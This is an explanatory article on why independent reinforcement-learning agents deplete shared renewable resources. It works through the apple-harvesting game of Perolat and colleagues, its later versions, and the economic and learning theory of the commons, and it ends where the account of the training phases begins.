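# Why independent reinforcement learners deplete shared resources, and what individual reward leaves out

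## Shared resources, independent learners and the apple-harvesting game

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The reward is a number the designer assigns to certain outcomes. Researchers developed the standard algorithms for a single agent acting alone, but many settings of interest contain several agents that learn at the same time and interfere with one another. A shared resource that grows back, such as a fishery, is one of the standard test cases.

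Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, put a group of learning agents into a simulated orchard. During one phase of training, the agents harvested so quickly and capably that they stripped the orchard in every round, and their own earnings fell. No single agent's reward was enough to show what was happening to the group. How the resource grows, what each agent learns from, and a few small numbers in the game's rules explain why agents that become more skilled all end up with nothing to harvest, and why their rewards can fail to reveal it.

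### A fishery as a common-pool resource

A common-pool resource is one that is hard to exclude users from and in which each unit taken is unavailable to the others. Perolat and colleagues list fisheries, groundwater basins, grazing pastures, irrigation systems and access to geosynchronous orbit. If the resource is renewable, its regrowth depends on its stock, the amount that remains. Users can harvest the regrowth indefinitely, but once they cut deep into the stock, they shrink the future supply as well.

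*Kant-Q* (2026), a paper on a learning algorithm for cooperation, includes a fishery example small enough to work through by hand. Five fishers share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month every fisher asks for a catch, and the fish that remain then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If fewer than five tons remain, the lake collapses permanently. If the lake is full and each fisher takes 10 tons, the remaining 50 tons double to 100, and the fishers can repeat this every month. If each takes 15 tons instead, 25 tons remain and grow back only to 50. The next month they ask for 75 tons in total, which is more than the lake holds, and they empty it. They have then averaged 25 tons each over two months, compared with 20 if they had each taken 10 tons a month. But they catch nothing after that, whereas at 10 tons a month each would have caught 30 tons by the third month.

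If four of the fishers keep to 10 tons while the fifth takes 15, the fifth gains five tons. But 45 tons remain instead of 50, and they double to 90 by next month instead of 100. If the fishers share that ten-ton shortfall equally, the fifth loses two tons and the other four lose eight in total. Those eight tons are an externality, an effect of one agent's action on the others that the agent's own reward does not include. A sole owner of the lake would bear the whole ten-ton loss, so would do better to leave the extra five tons in the water.

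*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) defines a social dilemma as a situation in which everyone does better if all cooperate than if nobody does, but individuals have a reason to defect. The reason may be greed, because a defector benefits from the others' restraint, or fear, because an agent that cooperates alone does worse than if it had also defected.

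Regrowth can depend on how much stock remains, instead of always doubling it. In the resource game of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), a stock S that survives the harvest grows by 2S(1 − S/k), where k is the carrying capacity, the most the environment can hold. If k is 100, a remaining stock of 50 adds another 50, while a remaining stock of 10 adds only 18. A stock of 90 would also add 18, but it has room for only 10. Growth is fastest at a middling stock, and an empty stock does not regrow. If every player defects in a single round, even a full resource falls to zero permanently. The apples in the orchard game behave in much the same way, although its rules do not specify such a curve.

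### How one agent learns

At each step, an agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a reward, which is often zero. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes. In the experiments discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and learning means changing the numbers inside it. An episode is one run of the game from start to finish, and an agent's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode.

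The quantity that the agents learn to maximise is slightly different. It is the discounted return, which gives later rewards less weight:

V = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here r₀ is the agent's reward now, r₁ is its reward one step later, and so on, while E is the average over all possible chance events and actions by the other agents. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. Perolat and colleagues used 0.99 as their default, so an apple 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now, and one 500 steps away counts for less than 0.01. A loss soon after a greedy harvest therefore affects the agent's objective considerably, while a loss half an episode later has almost no effect on it.

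Three learning algorithms recur in the research on this game.

- DQN (deep Q-network), which Perolat and colleagues used, learns to estimate the value of each action, usually picks the action with the highest estimate, and trains repeatedly on a store of past experience.
- A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which Hughes and colleagues used, adjusts the policy directly from recent experience, making an action more likely if it turned out better than the agent's own estimate had predicted.
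- PPO (proximal policy optimization) also adjusts the policy directly from recent experience, but limits how far a single update can move it.

All of them need some randomness to discover anything. The DQN agents of 2017 started by choosing every action at random, and the share of random actions then fell steadily to one in ten.

### Several agents in one game

The formal model for several agents is a Markov game. In the orchard, the game's state includes the position of each agent and each apple. All the agents act at once, and each receives its own reward. The current state and the agents' joint action determine the probabilities of the next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on how the game reached the current state. The orchard game is also partially observable, since each agent sees only part of the map, and general-sum, since one agent's gain need not be another's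 loss and all of them can do well or badly together.

An independent learner is an agent that uses a single-agent algorithm to learn from its own observations and reward, treating the other agents as part of its environment. It never learns what rewards the others received, and it has no way to make agreements with them. It can respond to their behaviour only when that behaviour changes its own observations or reward.

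A well-known weakness of this arrangement is that each independent learner treats the other agents as part of its environment, so its environment changes as they learn. Early in training, an agent may leave some apples on a patch and find them there when it comes back. Later, when its neighbours have become faster, the same restraint may earn it nothing, even though the rules of regrowth haven't changed. Perolat and colleagues acknowledge that the presence of other learners breaks the Markov assumption behind their algorithm. They used it anyway because they wanted to describe the behaviour that emerges when agents learn side by side, not to prescribe the best way to learn.

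### The rules of the 2017 game

The game takes place on a grid with walls, apples and twelve agents. The apple mechanism comes from laboratory experiments with people that Marco Janssen and colleagues published in 2010. An agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it collects and 0 otherwise. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) call this scheme egocentric in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*. It is an individual reward, which depends only on the agent's own harvest. The alternative is a common reward, which all agents share and which depends on the whole group's harvest.

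At each step an agent can move one square in any of four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam. It sees 20 squares ahead and 10 squares to either side, but nothing behind it. It sees itself as blue and every other agent as red, so it cannot tell a greedy neighbour from a restrained one by colour.

The beam tags any agent it hits and removes that agent from the game for 25 steps. Tagging does not directly change either agent's reward, but the tagged agent cannot harvest while it is out, and the tagger spends time chasing and aiming that it could have spent collecting apples. In the laboratory experiments, participants could instead pay a fee to fine one another. Perolat and colleagues argue that removal is more realistic because it acts within the game and not only on the scores.

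An episode lasts 1,000 steps, after which the game resets to its initial state with the apples back in place. Depletion, meaning the fall of the stock to a level from which it cannot recover within the episode, therefore never carries over into the next episode. The agents do keep what they have learned from one episode to the next.

The designers also sized the large open map so that one agent alone cannot remove all the apples, but several harvesting at once can do so fairly easily. For single-agent experiments they used a much smaller map, on which even an agent moving at random will sometimes take all the apples.

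### Regrowth, and why the last apple matters

Apples grow back only at fixed sites, and the chance of regrowth at an empty site depends on how many apples are already growing within a radius of 2 squares. In each step the chance is:

- 0 if there are no apples within the radius
- 0.01 if there are 1 or 2
- 0.05 if there are 3 or 4
- 0.1 if there are more than 4

In a patch of five apple sites arranged in a plus sign, for example, with no other apples nearby, every site lies within two squares of every other, so all the remaining apples count towards regrowth at each empty site. The expected number of new apples per step is the number of empty sites multiplied by the chance of regrowth at each.

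| Apples left | Empty sites | Chance per empty site | Expected new apples per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The patch is most productive with three apples on it. An agent that stayed nearby and picked only the apples beyond those three could expect about 100 apples over a full episode, while one that stripped the patch on arrival would get five.

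A patch harvested down to a single apple can still recover. If every agent then leaves it alone, it refills in a little under 90 steps on average. Taking the last apple ends regrowth there for the rest of the episode, yet it earns a reward of 1, the same as the first apple.

An agent on its own has no reason to take the last apple except near the end of the episode, as Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) point out in *Melting Pot 2.0* for a later version of the game. When other agents are present, it has a reason to take the apple sooner, because another agent may take any apple it leaves. In the plus-shaped patch, a single remaining apple has about a 1 in 25 chance per step of producing a second one. Suppose a rival has a 1 in 10 chance per step of taking the remaining apple. The odds are then about five to two that the rival takes it before another grows. If that happens, the patch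 stops producing apples anyway, and the agent that held back has one apple fewer than if it had taken the last one itself.

### Later versions of the game

Researchers have rebuilt the game several times since 2017, and the name "harvest" now covers environments with quite different settings. In their version, called Harvest, Hughes and colleagues reduced the group to five agents and replaced removal with a fine, so that a successful hit with the beam takes 1 point from the agent that fired it and 50 from the target. They placed the apples in loosely connected regions, so a sustainable policy has to favour the dense regions and spare the apples that link one patch to the next.

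Commons Harvest is the version of the apple-harvesting game in Melting Pot, DeepMind's large collection of multi-agent test environments. Its open map had sixteen agents in the first edition of Melting Pot, introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), and has seven in the second (Agapiou and colleagues). *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes the map's layout as four large patches and two small ones. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rewrote the environments to run on graphics processors, which made training at least 50 times faster. Their agents receive a grid of numbers that stand for objects, whereas Melting Pot's agents receive an image.

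| Version | Agents | Field of view | Regrowth chance per step, by apples nearby | Effect of the beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | 12 | 20 squares ahead, 10 to each side | none: 0; 1–2: 0.01; 3–4: 0.05; more: 0.1 | Removes the target for 25 steps |
| Harvest, Hughes and colleagues | 5 | 15 × 15 | none: 0; 1: 0.005; 2: 0.02; 3 or more: 0.05 | Fines the target 50 and the user 1 |
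| Commons Harvest, Agapiou and colleagues | 7 | 11 × 11 | none: 0; 1: 0.001; 2: 0.005; 3 or more: 0.025 | Removes the target for a time |
| SocialJax, Guo and colleagues | 7 | 11 × 11 | Same as Commons Harvest | Makes the target respawn |

Melting Pot and SocialJax both offer three maps for the game. The open map has walls only around its edge, so every agent can reach every patch. The closed map puts apples in rooms with a single entrance, which one agent can defend with its beam. On the partnership map, each room has two entrances, so two agents must guard it together, and each depends on the other not to over-harvest the apples inside.

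SocialJax also uses the word "independent" somewhat loosely. In Guo and colleagues' main PPO experiments, all the agents share one neural network, which speeds up training. Each agent still acts on its own view of the map and, with individual rewards, is credited only for its own apples. The experiments also include runs with separate networks and runs with a common reward.

The regrowth chances differ by more than the table may suggest. With one apple left on the plus-shaped patch, the average wait for a second is about 25 steps under the 2017 rule, 50 in Harvest and 250 in Commons Harvest. A mistake that delays the 2017 agents briefly can delay agents in Melting Pot for much of an episode. The numbers can also differ between copies of the same version. The documentation for *Commons Harvest* in meltingpot-pz, a third-party port, lists a one-apple chance of 0.0025 for the open map, while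 Agapiou and colleagues give 0.001. Raw returns from different versions are therefore not comparable, and a group that sustains its apples under one set of numbers might well exhaust them under another.

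## What theory predicts about self-interested users and learners

The economic theory of overused commons describes users who know how the resource grows and who choose the harvest that is best for themselves, given what the others do. Learning agents start without that knowledge, so the theory applies to them only if trial and error leads them to the same harvests.

### The externality argument

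Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, attributed overfishing to the sea yielding no economic rent, which is the surplus of the catch's value over the cost of catching it. Where anyone may fish, boats keep arriving as long as one more boat can cover its own costs. Each new boat reduces what the others catch but does not compensate them, and the surplus that a single owner could have kept disappears. *Group Decisions in Biodiversity Conservation* describes the end point, known as the bionomic equilibrium, as a population so depleted that the expected return does not justify even minimal fishing effort.

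Garrett Hardin made the argument famous in a 1968 essay, "The Tragedy of the Commons", about herders who share a pasture. A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain and bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass, so every herder keeps adding animals. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that Hardin traced the idea to lectures from the 1830s, and that economists usually credit Gordon and Anthony Scott with first stating the modern theory.

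Suppose taking one more unit now reduces the group's later harvest by L units, and the loss is spread evenly over N users. The taker gains 1 unit and loses L/N, so the taker comes out ahead whenever L is less than N, although the group as a whole loses whenever L is more than 1. In the lake with five fishers, the group lost two tons the next month for each extra ton caught, and the fisher who caught it bore only two-fifths of a ton of that loss. Among twelve users, a user would gain by taking an apple even if the group lost eleven later apples as a result.

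Karpoff (2021) objects that Hardin blamed free choice in a world of limited capacity, and so proposed coercion as the remedy, whereas Gordon's tradition looked at property rights. The orchard fits Gordon's account better, because on the open map no agent has any claim to an apple it leaves on the tree.

This arithmetic doesn't show how far the stock will fall. As the stock shrinks, L grows, and at some point even a user who bears only a small fraction of the loss may do better to hold back. Finding that point requires a model in which users look ahead.

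### A fishery whose users look ahead

*The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) supplied the standard model of a shared, renewable resource. Two countries fish the same waters, and each takes into account both the growth of the fish population and the other's catch. If a stock y remains after one season's fishing, the next season starts with y^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Stocks are measured in units that make an unfished population settle at 1. Each country maximises the discounted sum of the logarithms of its own catches, so doubling a small catch is worth as much to it as doubling a large one.

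The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no user can do better by changing its own policy alone. Each user takes a fixed share of whatever stock it finds. For N users, *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018) gives that share as

w = (1 − αγ) / (αγ + N(1 − αγ))

where γ is the discount factor. The share that all of them together leave in the water is then αγ / (N − (N − 1)αγ). With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, the steady stock happens to equal the share left.

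| Users | Share left, and steady stock | Total catch per season | Catch per user | Catch per user under the best joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.249 |
| 2 | 0.311 | 0.214 | 0.107 | 0.125 |
| 12 | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.005 | 0.021 |

Two users cost themselves about a seventh of what they could have caught. Twelve lose about three-quarters.

The reason becomes visible if one writes the share left in another way:

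share left = αγ × (1 − (N − 1)w)

The first factor, αγ, is the share that a sole owner would leave. The second is the fraction of any extra fish next season that the other users will not take. With two users, the other one takes 34%. With twelve, the other eleven take 85%, so a user who leaves a fish in the water is saving it mostly for them.

When users switch from restraint to overuse, their catches rise at first and then fall below the original level. Suppose twelve users have been following the best joint plan and then all switch to the equilibrium policy. Each user's catch rises from 0.021 to 0.037 in the first season, drops to 0.014 in the second, and keeps shrinking towards 0.005.

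Even so, the fish never die out. Under this growth rule, a small stock grows very fast. With α = 0.5, a stock of 0.0001 becomes 0.01 in one season. Logarithmic utility also makes a season with no catch infinitely bad, so no user would risk an empty sea. The orchard lacks both protections, because regrowth slows as apples disappear and an agent that collects nothing scores zero.

Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, show how much the growth rule matters. They keep the same users but let whatever remains grow by a constant percentage each season. With γ = 0.95, two users who coordinate leave 95% of the stock, so it expands over time if the remainder grows by more than 5.3% a season. Two self-interested users leave about 90%, which raises the threshold to 10.5%. At 8% growth, the stock would therefore expand without limit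 if the users coordinated and shrink towards zero if they were self-interested. For twelve self-interested users, the same formula gives a threshold of 63%.

### Commitment, memory and patience

Users overuse this fishery because they adjust their catches to the current stock. Amir and Nannerup also consider users who each fix a complete schedule of catches at the start and cannot revise it. These users reach the best joint plan without any agreement. Because the others' catches are already fixed, a fish that one user leaves in the water does not lead the others to catch more, and all its offspring are available to the user who left it. The second factor in the formula above therefore becomes 1. Amir and Nannerup suggest that a regulator could collect binding catch plans in advance, but they warn that the scheme works only if growth is predictable and users do not also affect each other through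 market prices.

Agents in the orchard, by contrast, choose actions from current observations, so they respond to whatever apples are in view, including those another agent has spared. In the fishery, that kind of response produces the worst overuse of any arrangement Amir and Nannerup compare.

Users who remember the past can do better. *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game* (Cave, 1987) analyses strategies that depend on the history of catches. In the simplest, called trigger strategies, users keep to an agreed catch as long as everyone else does, and return permanently to the overuse equilibrium once somebody takes more. A user tempted to cheat must weigh one large catch against poorer seasons ever after. With α = 0.5 and two users, this threat can sustain the best joint plan if the discount factor γ is above about 0.55. With twelve users, the threshold is only about 0.62. A discount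 factor of 0.95 is well above both thresholds.

Independent learners may not meet the other conditions for a trigger strategy, which requires users to observe who took too much, remember it and carry out a punishment that hurts everyone. The orchard agents see only part of the map and cannot tell their neighbours apart by colour. They would also have to discover both restraint and punishment by trial and error, and an agent that tries either one loses reward if the others have not yet learned the other.

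Users can avoid overuse even without memory, when they respond only to the current stock. *The Tragedy of the Commons?* (Dutta and Sundaram, 1993) characterises all the equilibria of this kind in games like the fish war, and gives an example in which the users harvest too little. In all these equilibria, however, the users' payoffs fall short of the best attainable.

According to *Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games*, a resource game has infinitely many equilibria if the resource is productive enough. In some of them, the stock stays close to its efficient level for an arbitrarily long time. If there are enough users, harvesting at the maximum rate is also an equilibrium, because a user gains little by leaving anything behind when everyone else is about to take all they can.

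Whether self-interested users deplete a shared resource depends partly on their patience. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) computed what four such users would do with a shared energy reserve that replenishes itself in *Draining the Energy Commons*. In their calculation, the users sustain the reserve at a discount factor of 0.95 and deplete it when they give less weight to later service.

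### The last apple

A similar comparison works for the last apple in a patch. The calculation is only an illustration and comes from no published study. Suppose one apple remains, and the twelve other squares within its radius are all empty apple sites. Under the 2017 rule each site regrows with a chance of 0.01 per step, so the patch can expect 0.12 new apples in the next step. A rival takes the remaining apple with chance q per step, and then nothing regrows. An agent beside the apple can eat it now for a reward of 1, or wait one step and eat whatever is there. Waiting is better if

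γ(1 − q) × 1.12 > 1

The largest q at which waiting still pays depends strongly on the discount factor and on the regrowth rule.

| Patch | Largest q at γ = 0.99 | Largest q at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 empty sites, chance 0.01 each (2017 rule) | 0.098 | 0.008 |
| 4 empty sites, chance 0.01 each (the plus-shaped patch) | 0.029 | waiting never pays |
| 12 empty sites, chance 0.001 each (Commons Harvest) | 0.002 | waiting never pays |

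These limits apply to all the rivals combined. If eleven others are equally likely to reach the apple, each must do so in fewer than about 1 step in 100, even in the most favourable case (q = 0.098). At γ = 0.9, the limit for each is about 1 step in 1,400.

An agent cannot choose q, because q depends on the other agents' policies. Holding back is the best response when rivals also hold back, since q is then small, but if they rush in, q is large and so is the advantage of rushing in first. The same regrowth rule and discount factor can therefore support either restraint or a scramble. Only measured payoffs can show whether the full game is a coordination problem of this kind.

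The calculation covers only one step ahead, but a patch left alone for longer would grow faster once it had three or more apples, so waiting is worth more than the formula suggests. The calculation also assumes that the waiting agent collects every new apple immediately, whereas in the game the agent would need time to walk to them and rivals would take some. It doesn't account for the fact that the agent could harvest elsewhere while it waits or use its beam to keep rivals away, or that it would have no reason to wait near the end of an episode.

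### What happens when users learn from their own returns

The calculations so far assume that users already know the growth rule and one another's policies. To see where learning from one's own return might lead, it helps to go back to the fishery and let each user take a fixed share of the stock every season, adjusting that share gradually in whichever direction raises its own long-run return. Write w₁ to w_N for the users' shares and s for the share left in the water. Apart from a constant and a change of scale, the return of user i is

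log wᵢ + [αγ / (1 − αγ)] log s

The first term rewards a larger share. The second is the cost of a thinner stock, which every user bears equally.

Twelve users start at the best joint plan, where each takes about 4.4% of the stock, again with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.95. If one user raises its share slightly, its own return rises at a rate of 22.9 from the larger catch and falls at a rate of 1.9 from the smaller stock, a net gain of 21.0. The other eleven each lose at a rate of 1.9, or 21.0 in total. The gain and the losses cancel exactly, as they should at the best joint plan, but the first user learns only about its own gain. So it takes more, as do the other eleven. They stop when the two effects on their own returns balance. By then, each takes about 7.8% of the stock, and only 7% of the fish remain after each season.

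*Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* offers an exact way to describe this drift. The fish war is a potential game, which means that there is a single function, the potential, that rises or falls by exactly as much as any user gains or loses by changing its own policy. With fixed shares, the potential and the group's total return differ in one number:

potential = sum of all log wⱼ + [αγ / (1 − αγ)] log s

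group total = sum of all log wⱼ + N × [αγ / (1 − αγ)] log s

The stock counts N times in the group's total, because all N users depend on it, but only once in the potential. Each small improvement in a user's own return raises the potential, which peaks at the overuse equilibrium. Users can therefore improve their policies at every step, given what the others are doing at that moment, while the group's total return falls.

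*Nested Extremum Seeking Converges to Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2026) reports a similar result for users who don't know the equations. It simulates a related fish war in which two countries continually adjust their consumption to lower their own costs. When they adapt at similar speeds, their behaviour moves towards the Nash equilibrium. If their speeds differ by a suitable amount, it can instead approach a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player leads and the other responds.

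### From better harvesters to an empty orchard

The orchard has no such convenient formula, but the same omission is present in the learning rule. Q-learning, the method on which DQN is based, keeps an estimate Q of how much return each action will bring, and corrects the estimate after every step:

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(o′, b) − Q(o, a) ]

Here o is what the agent observed, a is the action it took, r is the reward it received and o′ is what it observed next. The maximum is over the actions b available after o′, and η sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets is the difference between what the agent has just experienced and what it had expected. It includes only the learning agent's own rewards and estimates.

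When an agent eats the last apple in a patch, it receives a reward r of 1. The patch is now barren, which may lower the agent's estimate of what it can collect next, so its update includes its own share of the loss but not the other agents' shares. The other agents may find less fruit and lower their own estimates, but those estimates concern their own observations and actions, so lowering them doesn't make the first agent any less likely to eat the last apple next time.

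Meanwhile, as the other agents learn to find apples faster, q rises and restraint loses value. An agent that keeps its estimates up to date will learn that waiting brings less reward than it used to, and will start to take apples sooner. That raises q for its neighbours, who then learn to take apples sooner too.

Agents deplete the orchard when they become skilled enough to harvest apples faster than the trees can replace them. A plus-shaped patch produces at most about 0.10 apples per step, so an orchard of twenty such patches could supply two apples per step, or one apple every six steps for each of twelve agents. While the agents harvest more slowly than that, the trees can keep up, and an agent that learns to reach apples faster earns more while taking little from the others. Once they all harvest faster, the stock falls below the level at which it regrows best, and the patches soon start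 to die. An agent's rewards can still favour speed at that point, because it earns less if it is slower than its neighbours. It could in principle learn that its own greed leaves it fewer apples later, but with eleven others harvesting, its own restraint may make hardly any difference to how long the patch lasts.

This explains how independent learners can come to deplete a shared resource, but it doesn't prove that they must, because the outcome depends on discounting, the number of agents, regrowth and how the map separates the agents.

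### Mathematical models of learning in a commons

*Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (Barfuss, Donges and Kurths, 2019) derives equations for how agents learn under three common methods: Q-learning, its close relative SARSA, and actor-critic learning, the family that includes A3C. The equations assume that each agent gathers an infinite amount of experience between policy updates. Chance then averages out, so the agents' current policies determine their next ones. Each agent's update averages over the other agents' behaviour but does not include their rewards.

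In two small environments, each with two agents, two actions and two states, the equations produced policies that sometimes settled down, sometimes cycled, and sometimes moved chaotically without ever repeating. So learners of this type need not reach an equilibrium, and calculating where one lies may not describe what they do.

The equations exclude environments with absorbing states, which the environment can never leave. A patch with no apples is such a state until the episode ends. The framework can therefore describe a resource that collapses and recovers, but not one that collapses permanently. Barfuss and Mann (2022), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, kept that restriction but let the agents observe the state of the environment only partially. Agents with a poorer view could learn better outcomes faster in some environments, and even overcome social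 dilemmas, though in others partial observation produced what Barfuss and Mann call catastrophic limit cycles. A limited field of view therefore cannot by itself explain why agents deplete an orchard.

Learning models of this kind can also show when concern for the future is enough to bring about cooperation. *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2020) studies a group whose members can cooperate to avoid an environmental collapse, from which recovery takes time. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's summary, *Collaboration in uncertain times can turn tragedy into comedy* (2020), the researchers added actor-critic learning dynamics to their analysis of incentives. If the collapse is severe enough and far enough off, the type of game changes as members give future rewards more weight. At first defection is each member's best choice whatever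 the others do, then it is best to do as the others do, and eventually cooperation is best whatever the others do. In other conditions, the tragedy remains even when members care strongly about the future.

In large groups, the harm that collapse must cause before the game changes type approaches a fixed amount per actor. If the same total damage is spread over more and more actors, each will eventually have too little reason to prevent the collapse. This extends the externality argument to include time and discounting.

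Paarporn (2023) asked in *The madness of people* whether more rational agents look after a resource better. In the model, some agents in a large population cooperate by consuming little, while the rest defect. Cooperators restore the resource more slowly than defectors degrade it. In Paarporn's main numerical example, the restoration rate is 0.8 times the degradation rate, so the resource recovers only if more than 56% of the population cooperates. When the resource is abundant, defecting always has the higher payoff. When it is exhausted, cooperating has the higher payoff only if at least a quarter of the others cooperate too.

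If agents imitate whoever is doing better, the resource always collapses under these conditions. Paarporn compared this with logit learning, in which agents know the current payoffs of both actions and are more likely to choose the better one as a rationality parameter β rises. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at very high β they almost always choose the action with the higher current payoff.

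| Rationality β | Outcome in Paarporn's example |
|---|---|
| Below 0.37 | The resource collapses |
| 0.37 to 5.68 | The resource settles at a level above zero |
| 5.68 to about 7.84 | The resource and the share of cooperators rise and fall in cycles; near the top of the range, some starting points lead to collapse instead |
| Above about 7.84 | The resource collapses |

Random choice cannot sustain the resource because only half the population cooperates, and 56% is needed. A moderate tendency to choose the better action helps, because cooperation becomes attractive as the resource runs low, while enough agents are still cooperating to make it worthwhile. As this tendency, β, increases, the sustained stock rises from zero to about 57% of its maximum. But highly rational agents nearly all defect while the resource is plentiful, and by the time it is gone, too few cooperators remain for anyone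 to gain by joining them. Paarporn derived the first two thresholds mathematically and found the third by simulation.

Paarporn's model differs from the orchard, so β is not a measure of skill and the second collapse does not describe what happens in the orchard. Paarporn's agents respond only to current payoffs, and they know what the action they did not choose would have paid. An independent learner estimates future rewards and learns only from the actions it takes. A defector in the model also consumes at a constant rate, whereas the agents in the orchard have to learn how to harvest, and their increasing speed explains much of the collapse. The models of Barfuss and colleagues also leave out this learning, because they replace the map, the walking and the aiming with a few abstract actions.

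*The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) examines what happens as the number of exploiters grows. One population has a "responsible" policy that could sustain the resource if it were alone. It shares the resource with M greedy populations, each with a decision-maker who sets how intensively it extracts. The decision-maker's payoff is the extraction rate multiplied by the level at which the resource eventually settles, so extracting more brings a larger share of a smaller stock.

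As M grows, every greedy population's payoff shrinks towards zero. The resource stock also falls towards zero unless members of the responsible population gain by cooperating with one another when the resource is nearly exhausted. If they do, the stock stays above zero however many greedy populations there are. In one numerical example, it remains at about 28% of its maximum from the first greedy population onwards. In another, where the incentive is weaker, it declines and levels off at about 9%.

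However, the stock's survival depends on an assumption about the decision-makers. Vahmian and Paarporn restrict them to combinations of extraction rates that do not destroy the resource, and find exactly one equilibrium in which all of them extract equally. Without the restriction, there are infinitely many other equilibria in which the resource is gone. In those, no decision-maker can save the resource by extracting less, because the others already extract too much. The decision-makers also know one another's choices and calculate their best responses. Vahmian and Paarporn do not model how they would learn to stay within the limit.

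## The 2017 experiment of Perolat and colleagues

In most laboratory work on common-pool resources, people decide only how much to take, so researchers can calculate what self-interested players would do and compare that with what people actually do. Janssen's experiments, in which people move around a landscape in real time, are too complicated for such a calculation. Perolat and colleagues therefore proposed to put learning agents in a similar landscape and observe what they did. In most of the theoretical models, an agent can choose to take less from the start, but an agent in the orchard has to learn to find apples before it can take too many, and nobody tells it that a patch can die.

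Perolat and colleagues were also interested in why many human communities manage a commons well, although theory predicts that self-interested users will generally overuse it. People can bargain, seek consensus and appeal to officials. The agents in the experiment could do none of this, so they could succeed only by trial and error.

### The agents and their training

Each agent learned separately with DQN, using its own observations and rewards. It saw an area of 20 by 21 squares, with three colour values per square, so its network took 1,260 numbers as input. The network had two hidden layers of 32 units each and eight outputs, one for the estimated value of each action. If the layers were fully connected, the network had about 42,000 parameters, which is tiny by deep learning standards.

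The network receives only the agent's current view and has no memory. An agent that turns away from a patch has no record of how many apples it left there, and one that returns after being tagged has no record of which agent tagged it. These agents therefore cannot carry out trigger strategies like those in the theoretical fishery.

The discount factor was 0.99. The share of random actions fell from 1.0 to 0.1, and these were chosen from all eight actions, including the beam. Each agent therefore fired about once every eight steps at the start, and random choice alone would still make it fire about once every 80 steps at the final exploration rate. Perolat and colleagues do not say how many episodes this decrease took, which makes their early results harder to interpret.

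DeepMind (2017) had already described such a beam in Gathering, a two-agent game in which the agents collect apples and can tag each other. There, too, a hit temporarily removes the other agent and earns no reward.

### Four measures of the group

Perolat and colleagues defined four social outcome metrics to track the group as a whole. The agents neither saw these metrics nor learned from them. In the formulas below, N is the number of agents, T the number of steps in an episode, Rᵢ the return of agent i, and E[ ] an average over episodes.

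**Efficiency** = E[ Σᵢ Rᵢ / T ]

Each apple is worth 1, so efficiency is the number of apples the whole group collects per step.

**Equality** = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

The fraction on the right is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. It adds up the differences in reward between every pair of agents and scales the sum by the total reward. Equality is 1 if all the agents earn the same, and 1/12, or about 0.08, if one agent out of twelve takes every apple.

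**Sustainability** = E[ (1/N) Σᵢ tᵢ ]

Here tᵢ is the average step at which agent i receives a reward. A group that harvests at a steady rate through a 1,000-step episode scores about 500. If it harvests steadily until step 500 and then finds nothing, it scores about 250. The metric measures when the agents collected apples and does not count those left on the trees.

**Peace** = E[ NT − Σᵢ Σₜ Iᵢ(t) ] / T

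Iᵢ(t) is 1 if agent i is out of the game at step t, and 0 otherwise. Peace is thus the average number of agents in play, with a maximum of 12 in a group of 12. Each hit removes an agent for 25 of the 1,000 steps, which lowers peace by 0.025, so 40 hits lower it by 1. Caftory and colleagues also divide by N, which makes the metric a proportion between 0 and 1, so their figures are not on the same scale as the original ones.

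The metrics have lasted. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) still reports all four for a version of the game with twelve agents.

### One agent alone

A single agent can also deplete its orchard, especially on the small map that Perolat and colleagues chose for this test, but it can then always earn more by switching to a more sustainable policy. The agent in the experiment learned to do this. Its return rose steadily during training, and its final policy was close to the best possible for that map.

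So DQN can learn to spare apples when no other agent is there to take them. This makes it less likely that the later collapse came from a basic inability of the algorithm to connect a harvest with the regrowth it prevents. However, the comparison is confounded because the researchers changed the map as well as the number of agents. In a small orchard, an agent soon returns to the sites it has stripped, so overharvesting lowers its reward while the discount factor still gives that loss considerable weight. On the large map, the same loss may come much later.

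### The group: plenty, collapse and recovery

On the large open map, Perolat and colleagues distinguished three phases of training.

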